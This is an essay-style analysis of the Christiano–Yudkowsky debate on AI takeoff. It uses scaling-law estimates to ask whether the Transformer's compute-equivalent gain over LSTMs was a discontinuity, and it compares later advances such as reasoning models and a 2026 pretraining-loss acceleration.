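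Carl Shulman, a researcher who shares much of Christiano's view, answered that the data are evidence about how progress is distributed among ideas. If a few ideas accounted for most progress, technologies with thousands of contributors would still advance in jumps. They mostly advance smoothly, and Shulman said past computer science did too. He expected very fast growth once AI systems improve AI. But he argued that a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle", and unlikely because such leaps are rare.

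Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a narrower defence. As she understood it, AI Impacts asked how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology that people are already putting lots of resources into. This assumes only that people try hard to improve both bridges and AI. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and compared it to using the record of earlier species, at the dawn of humanity, to estimate how likely a species was to leave the atmosphere. Bensinger agreed that the data were some evidence, but thought they counted for very little compared with direct evidence about AI, such as what current language models can do.

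Yudkowsky's main example was the Wright brothers' aircraft, which flew when earlier machines had not. Cotra replied that the first flight did not immediately change the cost of travel per mile. Christiano expects smooth progress on measures like this, which many people work to improve. AI Impacts also distinguishes a jump in an ongoing trend from a measure's first rise above zero. Jumps in ongoing trends are rare, but every measure that starts at zero must leave zero at some point, so the low base rate for jumps does not cover first flights.

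The Transformer improved an existing trend in a field where several companies were competing, so it is a closer test of Cotra's question than any ship or bridge. It is weaker evidence about a system that can do something no earlier system could do at all. Christiano thinks AI has already had its first flight, with systems such as AlexNet, and that a long period of improvement remains, like the one that followed in aviation. Yudkowsky thinks the first flight of general intelligence is still to come.

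## How the gain grows with training compute, and whether one as large has followed

Christiano and Gwern disagreed about how recurrent networks would have done with far more training compute. Researchers can study this by training recurrent networks and Transformers at several sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The usual curve is a scaling law, in which a model's error falls as a power of its training compute $C$, towards a floor that no model can beat because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the error above this floor, called the reducible error, is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for LSTMs and $bC^{-\beta}$ for Transformers. A larger scaling exponent ($\alpha$ or $\beta$) means that this error falls faster.

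The compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer. If a Transformer needs compute $C'$ to match an LSTM trained with $C$, then $b\,C'^{-\beta} = a\,C^{-\alpha}$. Solving for $C'$ and dividing $C$ by it gives

$$G(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows with compute.

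For example, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted these curves to small language models and got $a = 39.7$, $\alpha = 0.067$, $b = 86.2$ and $\beta = 0.093$. The formula then gives:

| LSTM training compute (FLOPs) | Reducible error | Transformer compute for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 3.36 | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 7 |
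| $10^{19}$ | 2.12 | $2.0 \times 10^{17}$ | 49 |
| $10^{22}$ | 1.33 | $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 339 |

Every thousandfold increase in compute raises the gain about sevenfold, so most of the gain did not appear in 2017, when researchers got only what was available at the scale they could afford. As budgets rose, error fell faster than it would have with LSTMs. On a graph of progress, this looks like a bend rather than a step, and AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity counts only steps.

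With the same constants, if developers had reached $10^{25}$ FLOPs with LSTMs before anyone found the Transformer, switching to it would have produced a gain of about 2,300-fold at once. Constants from such small models are unreliable at that scale, but the increase in the gain with compute supports Gwern's point that the gap would have kept growing.

### Early comparisons

The first studies had conflicting results on whether the exponents differ between designs. Gundlach and colleagues list two that found little difference: *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) and *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal and colleagues, 2022). The second is about machine translation, and if its result also holds for compute, the Transformer's advantage in translation would have stayed near its 2017 size.

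For general text, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs fell behind Transformers as models grew. LSTMs kept up on the first words of a passage but did worse on later ones, where prediction can depend on distant context. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared the two designs on speech. Gwern cited its exponents, 0.197 for Transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, and noted that Transformers were about twice as efficient in the tested range. He extrapolated this to the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and got an advantage of only about sixfold. He considered that a lower bound, because the speech models were already so close to the error floor that a better design could improve on them only slightly.

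### Estimates from published results

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results instead of new experiments. They fitted a scaling law with a term for steady algorithmic progress to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, 103 of them Transformers. They then added a factor that lowers the reducible error of every Transformer by the same proportion.

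The best estimate of that reduction was 4.6%. Because error falls slowly as compute increases, this is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Ho and colleagues also found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a 7.2-fold gain equals nearly two years of progress, which is more than the one-year jump in German translation scores but far short of ten years.

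The method assumes the same proportional reduction at every scale, so it could not have detected a gain that grows strongly with scale. The estimated gain is 6.6 at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and 7.2 at $10^{25}$. Versions of the model with different or changing exponents fitted the data almost as well, so the data provide little evidence about whether the gain grows with scale. Ho and colleagues also did not control for passage length, and longer passages might favour Transformers.

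They also looked for a change in the rate of progress by comparing the rate before and after several cutoff years. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, but the other cutoff years mostly gave only slight differences. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a weaker one.

Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study, by Ho and colleagues, for a 60-fold gain. They probably took the number from a passage that mentions the 61-fold reduction in training compute that Hernandez and Brown found in translation. The 61-fold figure compares the Transformer with an LSTM translator from 2014, so it includes three years of progress in all methods.

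*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of 20 to 50 times, taking both ends of the range from Vaswani and colleagues' table. For the lower end, it divides $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs by the base Transformer's $3.3 \times 10^{18}$. It describes the first number as the training compute of the best earlier system for French, but the number is the ConvS2S ensemble's training compute for German. The upper end compares the same ensemble's training compute for French with the large Transformer's. Both ends therefore depend on ensembles of eight models, while single models gave ratios of 3 to 7. This estimate and the estimate of 60 times are not independent support for a large gain in language modelling, because both come from translation and use unfavourable baselines.

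### Training both designs side by side

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. They used the same web text to train LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training update) separately for each design and fitted a curve to its best results at each level of compute.

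The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loose error target, and 29 times as much to reach a tighter one. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77 times at the scale of 2017 training runs. At the 2023 scale, estimated at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers is 352 times. The estimated total gain from all the innovations considered is 3,360 times. Because separate gains multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which researchers adopted around 2022, contributes 3.7 times, and everything else contributes 2.6 times.

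Later improvements to the Transformer explain little of this growth. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four changes made since 2017. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and the four changes together saved only a quarter of the compute. The gain in these experiments grew mostly because of more compute, whereas Yudkowsky had suggested that further inventions might multiply an idea's initial gain.

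A 77-fold gain is also much larger than the ratios for single translation models. One likely reason is that the LSTM in these experiments had no attention, while the leading translation models of 2017 did. The figure therefore includes the gain from attention in general as well as from removing recurrence. But Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, not GPU time, so they left out the Transformer's more efficient use of parallel chips. Even if 77 is right, it equals only about 4.4 years of progress at Ho and colleagues' average rate. That average includes the Transformer, so the jump could be somewhat larger relative to earlier progress.

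The 2023 number is much less certain than the measurements at small scale because it requires extending the curves to more than ten thousand times the compute of the largest experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the LSTM's curve held fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOPs.

The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer, although a two-layer version did worse at every size. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent. Training also passed corrections back through only 32 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, which may have kept the LSTM from learning connections between more distant tokens. But the passages were only 128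 tokens long, so the Transformer had little chance to benefit from distant context either.

Measured progress also depends on the reference model. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute rises. The series' efficiency advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who measures against LSTMs could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody invented a better algorithm. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep this distortion small.

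### Newer recurrent networks

Gundlach and colleagues excluded later versions of the LSTM, such as xLSTM, which appeared in 2024. Their result therefore applies to recurrent networks from around 2017, and newer ones seem to have closed the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), by the developers of xLSTM, reports that xLSTM has lower error than Transformers for the same training compute.

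This is evidence that recurrent networks don't have to stop improving at large scale. But the version tested lacks the step-by-step dependence that slowed LSTM training, and it stores and retrieves information with queries, keys and values, as attention does. It also came seven years after the Transformer, so it is weak evidence of what researchers would have built in 2018 without the Transformer.

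### Testing the 2021 forecasts

Christiano expected that within a few years, any clever idea worth more than a fourfold increase in compute would greatly surprise him. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the Transformer's. The gain from mixture-of-experts networks may exceed fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several comparisons and put it at no more than about twofold, while Sanderson and colleagues put it at about sevenfold, based on the training speed-up of one model. Sanderson and colleagues also think the largest benefits come in runs above $10^{23}$ FLOPs, so both estimates could be right at different scales. But the idea is older than the Transformer, and Christiano had already mentioned it in 2021 as too small an advance to count, so a large gain today would mean that he underestimated a known idea rather than that someone had found a new one.

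Reasoning models are a better test. Developers pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

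A tenfold gain is well above Christiano's threshold, and it came about three years after he set it. It is the best evidence against his forecast, but it has two weaknesses. Reasoning models use much more compute every time they answer, which a comparison of training runs leaves out. The gain also may not come from one idea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that developers began using more compute per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up around that time on three of Epoch's four measures of capability, but not on the fourth, a set of coding tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

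The gain also looked more like a faster rate of progress than a sudden jump. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that an index of AI capability began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether this was the same change happening later. If so, the timing depended on when each company invested in large-scale reinforcement learning, and not just on when the idea became known.

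A still sharper change followed in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in six months as it did in about three and a half years at the old one. On this measure, OpenAI's models are now further ahead of their earlier trend than the Transformer was on German translation.

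But the earlier trend was unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. He also reports a concern, which he doubts, that the bend is partly a measurement artefact. However, the test sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period.

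There is no sign that one idea caused the acceleration. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), attributes it to two years of accumulated research and a delayed increase in scale. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model released around the time of the acceleration as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those years, so it had unused compute to apply once it solved the problem. OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. If gw is right, many modest improvements produced a sharper acceleration than any known single idea since the Transformer because they arrived together.

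*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling study, cautions that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A major new idea in reinforcement learning would therefore not show up in the loss.

Public research offers some support for Christiano. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained every combination of open model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs per run, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better models as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The combined gain from six years of public changes to architecture, optimisers and training settings was therefore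 slightly below Christiano's fourfold threshold for a single idea. The data gains were larger, but they came from broader collection and successive improvements in filtering.

But tests at this scale can miss the kind of gain the Transformer brought. Patel and Han themselves think the main benefit of model research was to make more compute usable, for example by keeping long training runs stable. A design that gains little at $10^{19}$ FLOPs could gain much more at $10^{25}$, and only a few companies can afford to check.

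A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came in November 2026. Yudkowsky had said that such a proof would fit his view better if it came before AI greatly accelerated the economy. Christiano had said that it would not surprise him much.
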